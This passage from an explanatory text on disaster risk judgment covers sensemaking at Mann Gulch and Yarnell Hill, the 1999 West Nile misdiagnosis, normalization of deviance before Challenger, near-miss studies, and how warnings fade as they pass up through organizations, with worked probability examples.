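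Officials may also fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* reports two experiments in which British participants read either a persuasive message or a balanced one that disclosed uncertainties. The balanced message did not reduce trust. However, University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes a study of a 2025 change in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's wording about vaccines. The study found that even subtle changes in language can affect how people see both vaccines and the authorities. The two findings are compatible if people's reactions depend on whether the stated uncertainty matches the evidence. When many large studies have looked for a harm and found none, suggesting that the question is wide open is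 also an error, because it ignores how thorough the search was.

Officials who state only confirmed facts can still describe the limits of the search for evidence. In January 1994 Kenneth Calman, Britain's Chief Medical Officer, said there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE caused Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) in humans. In October 1995 he said there was currently no scientific evidence linking eating meat to CJD, but added that the disease's long incubation period made it important to continue surveillance for some years. Listeners could infer from this that it was too early to know, but in the same statement he also told them that beef was safe to eat.

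## Sensemaking and how it breaks down

So far, the duty officer at the chemical plant has known to ask whether the tank was leaking. In many emergencies, people first have to work out what kind of situation they are in, while already responding to it. The organizational psychologist Karl Weick studied this process, which researchers call sensemaking.

In Weick's view, people rarely wait until they understand a situation. They settle on a plausible account, act on it, and use it to interpret whatever they notice next. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) quotes the question he used to sum this up: "How can I know what I think until I see what I say?"

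Acting to understand a situation also changes it. Someone who opens a door to check for a fire can let in air that feeds it. Weick (1988), in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, argued that the actions people need to take to understand a crisis often make it worse. Early actions also affect what evidence people find. In the Academy of Management's *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*, the researcher Sally Maitlis gives the example of governments in the first weeks of COVID-19, whose decisions about whether to treat the disease as flu-like or airborne shaped what they saw next.

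### Wrong numbers and wrong frames

The account that people settle on is their frame, and it determines which observations they treat as relevant and how they interpret them. Suppose a tank has leaked 200 barrels of solvent and the duty officer estimates 20. The officer has correctly framed the problem as a leak, so each new reading of the tank's level will help correct the estimate. If the officer instead believes that the sensor is broken, a falling level looks like more proof of that. The officer sends for an electrician, who tests the wiring but doesn't check the tank for leaks.

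A wrong frame can interfere with Bayesian updating in two ways. It can leave out the true explanation, as when the fire ecologists gave a million-acre fire no probability. Odds of zero stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. A wrong frame can also lead people to treat a relevant observation as irrelevant, which amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. Normalcy bias has this effect when people assume the day is ordinary, but a wrong frame can also be alarming.

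Holt and Cornelissen (2014), in *Sensemaking Revisited*, describe a deadly example from Weick's work on the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India. Decision-makers kept thinking of the plant as "a factory that's stopped" while it was leaking gas. How people frame a problem also affects who handles it. OpenAI, for example, at first treated an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as a security matter, which made it a natural job for security staff.

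### The Mann Gulch fire

Weick's most famous case is a forest fire in Montana that killed 13 men on 5 August 1949. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) takes its facts from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by parachute, landed in Mann Gulch at about 4 p.m. and met a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone. The fire covered less than 100 acres. The spotters on the plane expected a "10:00 fire", the crew's term for one they would have under control by ten the next morning. The crew's only radio broke when its parachute failed to open.

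The men ate supper and set out at about 5:10. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, worried that the thick forest near the landing site could become a "death trap", so he had his deputy lead them across the gulch and down toward the river. He rejoined them at 5:40. Soon afterwards he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was only 200 yards ahead, coming toward them.

Dodge turned the crew around and led them up a steep slope covered in tall grass. The flames behind them were 30 feet high and soon moving at 610 feet a minute, or about 7 miles an hour. He shouted at the men to drop their tools. Then he lit a second fire in the grass ahead and ordered them to lie down with him in the ashes, where the main fire would have nothing left to burn. Nobody obeyed. Dodge survived in the ashes, and Sallee and Rumsey, who had stayed together, escaped through a crevice in the ridge, but everyone else died.

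Weick's explanation has two parts. The first is that the men kept thinking of the fire as a 10:00 fire after that no longer fit what they saw. The flames looked intense, but Dodge had stopped to eat and one of the crew was taking photographs, so the men concluded that the fire could not be very serious. The students in Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room drew a similar conclusion from one another's calm.

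The second part is the loss of the crew's roles. The deputy normally walked at the back and repeated the foreman's orders. While he was leading, nobody did that job, and the line of men spread out. The order to drop their tools then took away their role as firefighters. Weick argues that the loss of roles and the loss of shared meaning made each other worse. Men who no longer felt part of a crew had little reason to trust a foreman they barely knew, and his order to lie down in a burning field made no sense to them.

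The evidence for what the men believed is thin. Maclean began collecting documents 27 years after the fire, when Dodge was long dead. Weick himself reports that an investigator had persuaded three witnesses to change their testimony about the timing. The official time of the deaths, 5:56, comes from one recovered watch, but another read 5:42, only two minutes after Dodge is supposed to have rejoined the crew.

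Weick may also have misread his source. *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a blog post by Thomas Basbøll, notes that, according to Maclean, smokejumpers called every fire they jumped a ten o'clock fire, so the phrase was not a judgment about this one. Maclean also wrote that after about an hour in the gulch, the men had stopped expecting to finish by morning. In Basbøll's view, the terrain deceived them by hiding the fire as it crossed. Holt and Cornelissen add, citing Basbøll's earlier work, that some of the men had dropped their tools well before Dodge told them to.

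These are serious objections to the claim that a stubborn belief killed the crew, but they don't entirely rule out a role for how the crew framed the fire. Basbøll quotes a passage from Maclean which says that attacking the fire from the rear "would make the job last longer". Men who thought this had raised their estimate of the hours of work ahead, but may still have seen the fire as a job rather than a threat to their lives. Dodge did see a threat and moved the crew because of it, but he could not see the fire crossing the gulch either.

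Weick's account is most convincing about the last few minutes. Dodge lit a fire to survive, but the men near him saw it without knowing his reason, and it looked like madness to them.

### Weick's four sources of resilience

*The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* proposes four things that could keep a group functioning when its frame fails. One is improvisation. Dodge seems never to have learned to light an escape fire, but he knew that a fire needs fuel and applied that knowledge in a new way. Another is what Weick calls a virtual role system, in which each member can picture the whole crew's work and take over any vacant role. With such a system at Mann Gulch, someone at the back could have started repeating orders.

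Weick also recommends an attitude of wisdom, by which he means having enough doubt about what one knows to stay curious. He thinks extreme caution is as harmful as overconfidence because both discourage people from looking further. Finally, he recommends respectful interaction, in which people take others' reports seriously, report honestly what they see, and don't abandon their own perceptions just because others disagree.

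Three survivors are not enough evidence that these habits save lives, and they did not all use the same method. Dodge improvised alone, while Sallee and Rumsey relied on each other. Weick cites better evidence on teamwork from Robert Ginnett's study of airline captains. Captains whom examiners had rated as excellent team leaders spent more time building the team when a crew first met. One told his crew that the airline assigned seats by seniority, not competence, and asked them to speak up about anything they noticed. The study supports preparing a team before an emergency, but it did not test whether such crews judge severity better.

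### Dead birds and the wrong virus

The New York outbreak of 1999 is better documented than Mann Gulch because investigators reconstructed it within a year, from dated records as well as interviews. In late August, a hospital in Queens reported several patients with encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. On 3 September, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that the cause was St. Louis encephalitis, a mosquito-borne virus found in much of the United States. The true cause was West Nile virus, which nobody had found in the Western Hemisphere before.

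Birds had been dying in the same area since early summer. GAO's *West Nile Virus Outbreak* (2000), a review by the investigative agency that works for Congress, describes two investigations that ran separately for weeks:

| Date in 1999 | Sick people | Dead birds |
|---|---|---|
| August | Queens hospital reports unusual cases | State pathologist examines about 400 dead birds |
| 3 September | CDC announces St. Louis encephalitis | Cause still unknown |
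| 10 September | CDC ecologist calls the bird deaths probably coincidental | Federal animal laboratory receives samples from the Bronx Zoo |
| 14–16 September | State sends brain samples to a researcher in California | Two federal animal laboratories find a virus that tests negative for St. Louis encephalitis |
| 21 September | Researcher in California begins genetic analysis | Connecticut laboratory reports the same virus in a crow and in mosquitoes |
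| 23–24 September | CDC and the California researcher find signs of West Nile or a close relative | CDC identifies a "West Nile-like" virus |

The bird deaths did not fit the diagnosis, because St. Louis encephalitis was not known to kill birds. On about 7 September, a state veterinarian asked colleagues in places where the disease had occurred whether birds had died there too. All who replied said no. Their answers could mean that New York had two unrelated outbreaks, or that it had one outbreak of something other than St. Louis encephalitis. CDC officials chose the first explanation and kept their diagnosis.

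An example with invented numbers shows how much dismissing the bird deaths as a coincidence could distort an official's judgment. Suppose an official is 95% sure of St. Louis encephalitis and gives a 5% chance to some virus that kills both people and birds. If the first diagnosis is right, a mass death of birds in the same place and weeks would be a coincidence, with a probability of perhaps 5%. If the second is right, the probability of those deaths might be 80%. The likelihood ratio is 16, which raises the chance of the other virus from 5% to 46%, but an official who dismisses the deaths leaves it at 5%.

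The original laboratory evidence was also weaker than it looked. The state's antibody tests had reacted strongly for St. Louis encephalitis, but those tests were known to also react to related viruses, so they were better evidence for the virus family than for St. Louis encephalitis in particular. The state laboratory had meanwhile been looking for the virus's genetic material. It told CDC of a negative result two days before the announcement, and by about 12 September it had run numerous further tests, all negative.

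The frame also affected which samples people collected. On 13 September, the CDC ecologist went to the Bronx Zoo to ask for blood from live birds as part of the investigation of the human outbreak. The head veterinarian refused because birds were dying and the zoo did not want to stress them further, but offered samples from dead ones. The ecologist said he could not test those because he was testing live birds.

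People working outside the main investigation did much to bring the evidence together. State officials, troubled by their negative results, gave brain samples to a visiting researcher who had new methods for identifying viruses. An animal laboratory that couldn't identify its virus sent it to CDC. The Connecticut laboratory misidentified its virus as St. Louis encephalitis, but the mistake was useful because it implied that the virus in the human outbreak might be killing birds after all. CDC then retested human samples for six related viruses and got a strong reaction for West Nile.

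Only part of the delay was a failure of interpretation. *West Nile Virus in the United States* notes that federal officials did not know at first that a state laboratory was already examining dead birds. The city's head of communicable disease did not learn until 22 September that these birds had encephalitis. Experts whom GAO consulted also considered it defensible to leave West Nile out of the first round of tests, because there were about 30 candidates and the virus had never appeared in the hemisphere.

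CDC complained that GAO had overstated the birds' role, since tests on human samples were pointing away from St. Louis encephalitis at the same time. *Crow deaths as a sentinel surveillance system for West Nile virus* (Eidson, Komar and colleagues, 2001) calls the bird deaths critical to identifying the virus. Tests on human samples might well have identified it in late September without the birds, but the birds offered a chance to identify it sooner.

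Officials took the danger to patients seriously despite the wrong diagnosis, but they underestimated how far the harm could extend. New York City began spraying against mosquitoes on the day of the announcement, and GAO judged that this was still the right response to West Nile. St. Louis encephalitis has a higher upper estimate for deaths among confirmed cases, 30% compared with 15% for West Nile. Officials thought they had a local outbreak of a familiar disease, but a virus new to the continent had arrived, and migrating birds could spread it. The outbreak killed seven people, and by August 2000 the virus had turned up in birds in four other northeastern states.

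### Questioning and replacing a frame

The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues (2007) offered a more detailed account of how people change their minds, the data-frame model. A few key observations suggest a frame, and the frame then tells people what else to look for and what will count as data. After that, people can do several things:

- elaborate the frame by filling in details, as CDC did when it surveyed mosquitoes to see how far the outbreak extended
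- question it when something does not fit, as the state laboratory did after its negative tests
- preserve it by explaining the misfit away, as the ecologist did with the birds
- replace it with another, after comparing the two if there is time

Keeping a frame despite an odd reading is often correct, because sensors flicker and laboratories contaminate samples. But explaining away anomalies one at a time is dangerous. Suppose that each of three independent anomalies has a 20% chance of occurring under the current frame and a 50% chance under a rival. Each alone gives a likelihood ratio of only 2.5 in favor of the rival, which is easy to dismiss, but together they give a ratio of 2.5³, or about 16. A team can guard against this by listing everything it has explained away and periodically asking how likely the whole list is under each frame.

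Klein and colleagues also argue that experts and novices reason in much the same way, but that experts know more frames. If so, telling people to keep an open mind will not help much when they have never heard of the right explanation. Klein and colleagues developed the model largely from accounts of real incidents. It usefully describes the choices people face, but it does not predict whether someone will question a frame or preserve it.

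### Doctors who fixate

Simulated emergencies let researchers watch people make those choices. Jenny Rudolph studied 39 trainee anesthesiologists as they treated a mannequin that became difficult to ventilate. The obvious diagnosis was bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways, but the usual drugs for it did not help because the problem was a blocked breathing tube.

The trainees behaved in four ways. Some stalled and never settled on a diagnosis they could act on. Others fixated on bronchospasm and kept treating it. A third group, whom Rudolph called diagnostic vagabonds, moved from one idea to the next without testing any properly. The fourth group, the adaptive trainees, chose a likely diagnosis, tested it, and moved on when it failed. They were the most successful at finding the blocked tube.

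The vagabonds' failure is more surprising, because they did what people who warn against fixation seem to recommend. To see why that doesn't work, suppose in a simplified case that there are four possible causes, each takes three minutes to test, and the patient has 12 minutes. A doctor who finishes each test before starting the next can check all four. One who changes course every two minutes never finishes a test, and one who fixates spends all 12 minutes on the first cause.

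Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll (2009) built a computer model of how acting, interpreting and thinking of new diagnoses affect one another. In the model, some bias toward the current diagnosis helped, because it kept the doctor on one idea long enough to test it. The model shows that these processes could produce the four patterns, but not that they did so in the trainees. The comparison between the groups also favors the adaptive trainees, because dropping a failed diagnosis is part of what put them in that group.

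Everyone in the exercise knew the patient was in trouble, so the exercise tested diagnosis more than severity judgment. De Keyser and Woods (1990) described a form of fixation closer to a low first estimate, in which people insist that nothing is wrong and blame abnormal readings on the instruments.

### Can the theory be wrong?

On 30 June 2013, 19 members of an elite firefighting crew died at Yarnell Hill in Arizona. They had left a safe, already burned area to walk to a ranch they also considered safe, and the fire caught them on the way. Parrish and colleagues think Weick's followers have paid too little attention to how fast a situation can change. They propose that the crew fell into a "trigger trap", in which each change in the weather forced them to start making sense of the fire again before they had finished their previous attempt.

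This is nearly the opposite of the error that Weick saw at Mann Gulch, and the evidence for it is mixed. At 2:02 p.m. the crew received a forecast of strong winds, which did not arrive as expected. A second warning, at 3:26, predicted winds of 40 to 50 miles an hour. The wind shifted at about 3:50, but the stronger gusts did not reach the south end of the fire until 4:30. The official investigators thought the crew might have mistaken the 3:50 shift for the predicted one. If so, the men reached a conclusion too early, as in Weick's original theory, rather than repeatedly starting again.

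Sensemaking theory is hard to refute because it can explain a disaster whatever the crew did with its frame. A crew that kept its frame was too rigid, one that lost it suffered a collapse of sensemaking, and one that kept revising it was in a trigger trap. Researchers also pick out the ignored cues after learning the outcome, and students in Fischhoff's research rated evidence as more relevant once they believed that the outcome it pointed to had happened. The famous papers leave out crews that expected a 10:00 fire and had it out by ten.

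Holt and Cornelissen raise a different objection, that sensemaking theory has itself become a frame. Researchers who use it look for a breakdown, a recovery and a lesson, and neglect experiences that do not fit this pattern, such as anxiety about nothing in particular. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, Holt and Cornelissen want researchers to treat such moods as a way of making sense of the world. An officer who feels uneasy without knowing why may have noticed something, but they do not show that unease is a reliable sign of danger, and their version of the theory would be even harder to test.

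A fair test would record what people believe before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers could give some control-room operators a misleading first explanation and others none, then show both groups the same anomaly, with a known likelihood ratio. If the frame matters as Weick says, the misled operators should revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule implies, given their starting odds. Rudolph's exercise came close to this design, but it gave all the trainees the same misleading start.

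These objections leave a narrower claim than Weick's, which is that people can keep a wrong explanation while accurate evidence against it accumulates. The New York records show this happening over about three weeks, but not how often it happens. The theory by itself also does not predict that first estimates will be too low, since a wrong frame can exaggerate the danger too. Experience may explain why the error tends to be in that direction. Maclean observed that a crew whose job is to put fires out while they are small learns little about big ones. Because most alarms, fires and outbreaks stay small, the frames that people know best will usually be the mild ones.

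## How repeated anomalies come to seem acceptable

Experience can also change what people count as a fault. If a tank's pressure alarm sounds every week for a year and nothing ruptures, operators may stop logging it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from expected performance because none has yet caused harm.

Vaughan developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* identifies the cause as a failed seal in a joint of the right booster rocket. Inspectors had been finding damage to such seals since 1981. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, describes how engineers and managers came to accept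 it. The process has four steps:

1. A part behaves in a way its designers did not expect.
2. Engineers analyze the behavior and conclude that the part can tolerate it.
3. The tolerated behavior becomes the new baseline.
4. When a larger deviation appears, people compare it with the new baseline instead of the original design, so it looks small.

The larger deviation then goes through the same analysis, and the baseline moves again. Vaughan considers the first acceptance the critical one because it set the precedent for the later ones.

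### The O-ring record

Two rubber O-rings sealed each booster joint, a primary ring and a secondary one behind it as a backup. NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected that hot gas would never touch either ring. The Rogers Commission compiled the record of what happened instead:

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas erodes a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches | Nobody raises it in the review before the next flight |
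| 41-B, February 1984 | Gas erodes primary rings in both boosters | NASA accepts that some erosion may occur |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot gets past primary rings, and a secondary ring shows heat effects for the first time | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring never seals and loses 0.171 inches, and the secondary ring behind it loses 0.032 | NASA imposes a launch constraint, then waives it for six flights in a row |

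The damage became much more frequent, and NASA accepted new kinds of it, but the erosion did not get steadily deeper. The damage on STS-2 remained the worst found in a field joint, the type between booster segments that failed on Challenger. The 0.171-inch erosion was in a nozzle joint, a different type.

The second step is clearest after 41-B. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA kept flying on that basis, with a margin of about 5%. The program also counted on the secondary ring, although NASA had formally recognized in December 1982 that it might not seal once pressure had bent the joint.

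The O-ring erosion in 51-B's nozzle joint was almost twice the calculated maximum of 0.090 inch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, told the commission that this limit applied only when the primary ring sealed, and this one had not. The program blamed its leak test, because putty in the joint could hide a bad seal, and raised the test pressure from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joint too. Mulloy replied that the field joints were already getting the stronger test.

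NASA and Thiokol both knew that the stronger test blew holes in the putty, through which gas could reach the rings. Nozzle rings had shown damage on 12% of flights when the test used 50 pounds, 56% at 100 pounds, and 88% at 200. Vaughan explains that the frequent erosion reassured engineers because they had expected it. But correctly predicting that damage would be common did not show that they knew how bad it could get.

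### What 24 safe flights could prove

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman objected that officials had treated this record as evidence that the next flight would be safe. The record was only weak evidence of safety, because even if each flight had a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 0.98²⁴, or about 62%.

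| Chance of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman estimated from nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets that a mature design fails about once in 50 flights. A shuttle had two such rockets, so the chance that at least one would fail was about 1 in 25 per flight, unless special care improved the odds.

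Suppose that someone in 1981 thought the true risk per flight was equally likely to be 1 in 50 or 1 in 100,000. Their estimate for the next flight would be the average, about 1%. A run of 24 safe flights has a 62% chance of happening if the risk is 1 in 50 and is almost certain if it is 1 in 100,000. The 24 safe flights therefore lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 38%, and the estimate for the next flight from 1% to about 0.76%. If the risk were 1 in 50, it would take about 150 flights for the chance of having had no accident to fall to 1 in 20.

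The Titan, an older rocket, had a longer record, with over a thousand similar joints flown and no failures. By the rule of three, a thousand trials without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3% per joint. The shuttle had six field joints, so even if they were as reliable as the Titan's, the upper bound for a whole flight was about 1.8%. George Morefield, the engineer who cited the Titan's record, thought the shuttle's joints were more likely to fail than the Titan's.

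This arithmetic also leaves out the damage. Suppose gas damages the rings on 5% of flights if the design is sound and on 50% if it is dangerous, including the 2% of all flights on which the shuttle is lost. The probability that a flight returns with damaged rings is then 5% for the sound design and 48% for the dangerous one, a likelihood ratio of 9.6 in favor of danger. The damage alone would give a ratio of 10, so the safe return barely weakens the evidence of danger. Someone who hears only that the shuttle returned safely will become slightly more confident in the design, when the full report should make them much more worried.

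Feynman made a similar point about the claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three", which was based on gas having burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test. If a new bridge cracks a third of the way through a beam under its normal load, he wrote, it has no safety factor at all. Engineers add a safety factor to cover the unexpected, and the beam is not expected to crack under that load.

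On the night before Challenger's launch, managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings and saw no link to temperature, because damage had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The pattern appeared when the commission included the undamaged flights. It counted damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was below 1%. The rings were at about 31°F when Challenger took off.

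### Experiments on near misses

Several of the damaged flights were near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. Dillon and Tinsley tested whether people treat such events as warnings in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Students and NASA personnel rated a project manager whose decisions led to either a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure. They gave the manager credit for luck, as people did when judging the surgeon in Baron and Hershey's bypass case.

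In another experiment, students made daily operating decisions for a simulated vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. All of them saw the same data on failures, but some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and those students made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley argue that near misses make people feel safer even when the risk they calculate is the same.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) extended the work to natural disasters in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. People who had experienced a near miss were less inclined to protect themselves, for example by buying flood insurance or evacuating. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports that this was true of professional risk experts as well as the public.

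Some reduction in fear can be reasonable. A house that stays dry through a severe storm is more likely to be on safe ground than an untested one. But if the water stopped an inch below the door because the tide happened to be low, the storm has shown that the house is in danger. The near-miss researchers make a related distinction on PreventionWeb, a United Nations website about disaster risk. People can read a near miss as proof that the system is resilient or that it is vulnerable. In later experiments, people who saw it as a disaster that had not occurred underestimated the next danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that "almost happened" were more willing to take precautions.

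After shuttle flight 51-B, one could emphasize that the backup ring had held, or that only one eroded ring had protected the crew from disaster. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, took the second view. In July 1985 he warned his managers that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held.

Most of these experiments used invented scenarios, but some evidence comes from real missions. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by Peter Madsen on two decades of anomalies in NASA's unmanned flights. NASA was more likely to report near misses as near misses when it emphasized safety over other goals, and when it emphasized the project's significance. The emphasis may not have caused the better reporting, since both could have followed from a recent accident.

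### Honest mistake or schedule pressure

Vaughan concluded that the Challenger launch was "mistake, not misconduct". In her account, managers followed every NASA rule for launch decisions, both during the years of O-ring damage and on the night before the launch. The engineers who opposed the launch had recommended flying after earlier damage, and their case that night was weak by NASA's usual standards. They wanted no launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight, but their charts included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F and data showing damage at 75°F. Managers at NASA's Marshall center challenged the argument, and four Thiokol managers then reversed the recommendation not to launch.

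Many people instead believe that managers knew the danger and gave in to schedule pressure. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress frequent flights that would largely pay for themselves. In March 1983, a NASA official waived the requirement for a working backup seal less than a week before a launch. Two other officials told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, though the man who signed it denied this. According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, the commission blamed Marshall and Thiokol managers for not acting promptly on a danger in the joints that they knew about or should have recognized.

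Vaughan points out that if managers had believed a morning launch was unsafe, NASA could have launched that afternoon, when forecasters expected 40°F to 50°F. Those temperatures were still below the engineers' limit, which weakens this evidence. Her claim about the rules also needs qualifying, because the commission found that the 1985 launch constraint never reached the next level of management, although NASA's problem-reporting rules required this. The finding does not show that anyone broke the rules knowingly.

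Schedule pressure and normalization may both have contributed, and Vaughan accepts that the pressure was powerful. She notes in *System Effects* that NASA stopped flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay them to study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating. The schedule thus raised the amount of evidence needed to stop a launch, and years of accepted erosion made the evidence about the O-rings look ordinary.

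It is harder to tell how far people believed the joint was safe. Feynman compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, answered that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because analysis and successful flights had convinced both engineers and managers that the joint was safe. Both could be right, since Feynman was describing the risk and Vaughan was describing what people believed. But the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and Boisjoly's memo suggest that by 1985 fewer people believed the joint was safe than the official recommendations implied, so "mistake" describes the early decisions better than the later ones.

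### When a relaxed standard is sound

Accepting an anomaly is often the right decision. The shuttle routinely returned from missions with unexpected damage to many parts, and most of that damage never led to a disaster. Vaughan and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which found the same pattern after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, both started from disasters, so their findings can't show how often accepted anomalies end in catastrophe. Critics therefore need a way to tell bad decisions to accept an anomaly from good ones without knowing the outcome.

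One way to judge whether a relaxed standard is justified is to ask what people learned before relaxing it. Suppose a tank's alarm sounds 50 times. If technicians inspect the tank each time and find it intact, with moisture in the sensor's connector, staff have good reason to treat the next such alarm as less urgent. If nobody inspects the tank and it doesn't rupture, they have learned very little, because a tank with a small leak usually doesn't rupture either.

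The shuttle's main engines are a less clear-cut case. NASA originally approved an engine for a given running time only if two others had run for twice as long without failing. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared, the earliest at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that time the limit. It then counted only a broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. The argument was that cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights. Feynman conceded that this might be true, and three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades that did not break. But he doubted that anyone knew how fast a crack could grow, and some later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds.

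A sound analysis should also make a prediction that can fail, as Thiokol's did after 41-B when it put the maximum erosion at 0.090 inches for both types of joint. That made the decision to keep flying in 1984 more defensible than the decisions after 51-B, when the program explained the failed prediction and kept flying. If NASA had agreed in 1984 to stop flying after any erosion deeper than 0.090 inches, it would have grounded the shuttle in June 1985, seven months before Challenger's last launch.

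## How warnings weaken inside organizations

An organization can underrate an event that some of its members have judged correctly. This can happen even when nobody has made a mistake, if the facts that would reveal the danger are spread among different people.

Suppose the chance of a serious leak at the chemical plant is 1 in 10,000 on an ordinary night. An operator sees an odd pressure reading, a guard smells solvent and a driver notices a wet patch under a pipe. The three observations are independent, and each is five times as probable with a leak as without one. Each person should therefore put the chance of a leak at about 0.05%, well below the 0.2% that justifies waking the manager. Nobody has all three observations, which together would multiply the odds by 125 and raise the chance to about 1.2%.

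In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner examined public inquiries into three disasters. He argued that each had an incubation period, in which events that contradicted people's beliefs about hazards accumulated without anyone noticing or understanding them. In his theory, this period ends when a precipitating event, often a small error, exposes the accumulated problems.

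Turner later analyzed 84 British accident reports. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) lists four common reasons he found why people miss warning signs during incubation: they make wrong assumptions, struggle to handle information in complex situations, overlook breaches of unclear rules, and are reluctant to fear the worst. Like most research on disasters, Turner's analysis left out the cases that ended harmlessly.

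Sometimes the facts never reach anyone who could combine them. At New Zealand's Pike River coal mine, where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010, workers filed many reports of hazards. *Preventing Major Disasters* explains that the company had no process for sorting the reports or passing them to a manager who could act, and that staff threw many away. LSE's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) points out that undertakers may also notice an unusual pattern of deaths before a government department does.

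### Reluctance to pass on bad news

People also keep bad news to themselves. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, short for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes a 1970 experiment in which Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people avoid passing on news simply because it is bad. They tried to rule out other motives, such as expecting punishment or already knowing the recipient. Participants learned that a stranger who was due to arrive should phone home about either good or bad news. They were less likely to pass on the full message when the news was bad.

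*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes a field experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. In every city except Madrid, people returned fewer cards with bad news than with good news. This difference appeared only when the message was important, which is when an organization most needs people to pass on bad news.

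People may hold back bad news because they fear distressing the recipient, as well as because they fear blame. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment in which 309 people were most reluctant to deliver news when it was bad, whether the recipient contacted them in person, by text or by email. The results fit a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern with looking good. If so, a manager who promises not to punish messengers will remove only part of the reluctance.

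*Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010) describes the MUM effect, a reluctance to pass on bad news, as a robust finding, but the experiments behind it don't directly show that it applies to emergencies. Most of them involved personal news for strangers, whereas a plant manager needs to hear about leaks as part of the job. They also tested whether people passed on a message, not whether they lowered an estimate of danger.

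Research on employees comes closer to the duty officer's situation. In *Unnoticed problems and overlooked opportunities*, Park, Tangirala and colleagues (2024) used surveys and experiments to study ambiguous threats, unfamiliar events that may or may not cause harm. Employees facing such threats can fail to notice problems at work, more so when they trust their manager. The proposed reason is that they expect a capable manager to deal with whatever comes up. If so, capable managers may hear fewer warnings than less capable ones.

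Other employees notice the problem but stay quiet. Georgia Tech's *Hyunsun Park's Research Discovers That a Preoccupation With Failure Empowers Employee Voice* quotes one who saw odd readings but "didn't want to raise a false alarm". World Economic Forum (2023) describes research that found some employees hold back a concern until managers are likely to be more receptive. Waiting makes sense for a proposal to change the shift schedule, but a leaking tank should be reported immediately.

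### What four small reductions do

Even mild softening adds up as a warning moves through an organization. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a rupture at 0.4%, twice the plant's threshold for action. If the estimate then passes through four levels of management and each lowers it by 20%, it ends up at about 0.16%, below the threshold.

| Who passes it on | Estimate | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
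| Engineer | 0.400% | 100% |
| First level | 0.320% | 80% |
| Second level | 0.256% | 64% |
| Third level | 0.205% | 51% |
| Fourth level | 0.164% | 41% |

The figure that reaches the director is only 41% of the engineer's estimate. The fourth reduction takes it below the 0.2% threshold, even though no single manager has done anything that looks like suppressing a warning.

A director who knew that every level cut the estimate by 20% could divide by 0.41 to recover the original figure. In practice the director has to guess the size of the cuts, and an estimate of 0.164% could have started as 0.25% if each level cut it by 10%, or as 0.68% if each cut it by 30%. Managers who fear blame for missing a danger may also exaggerate, so the errors need not all go in one direction.

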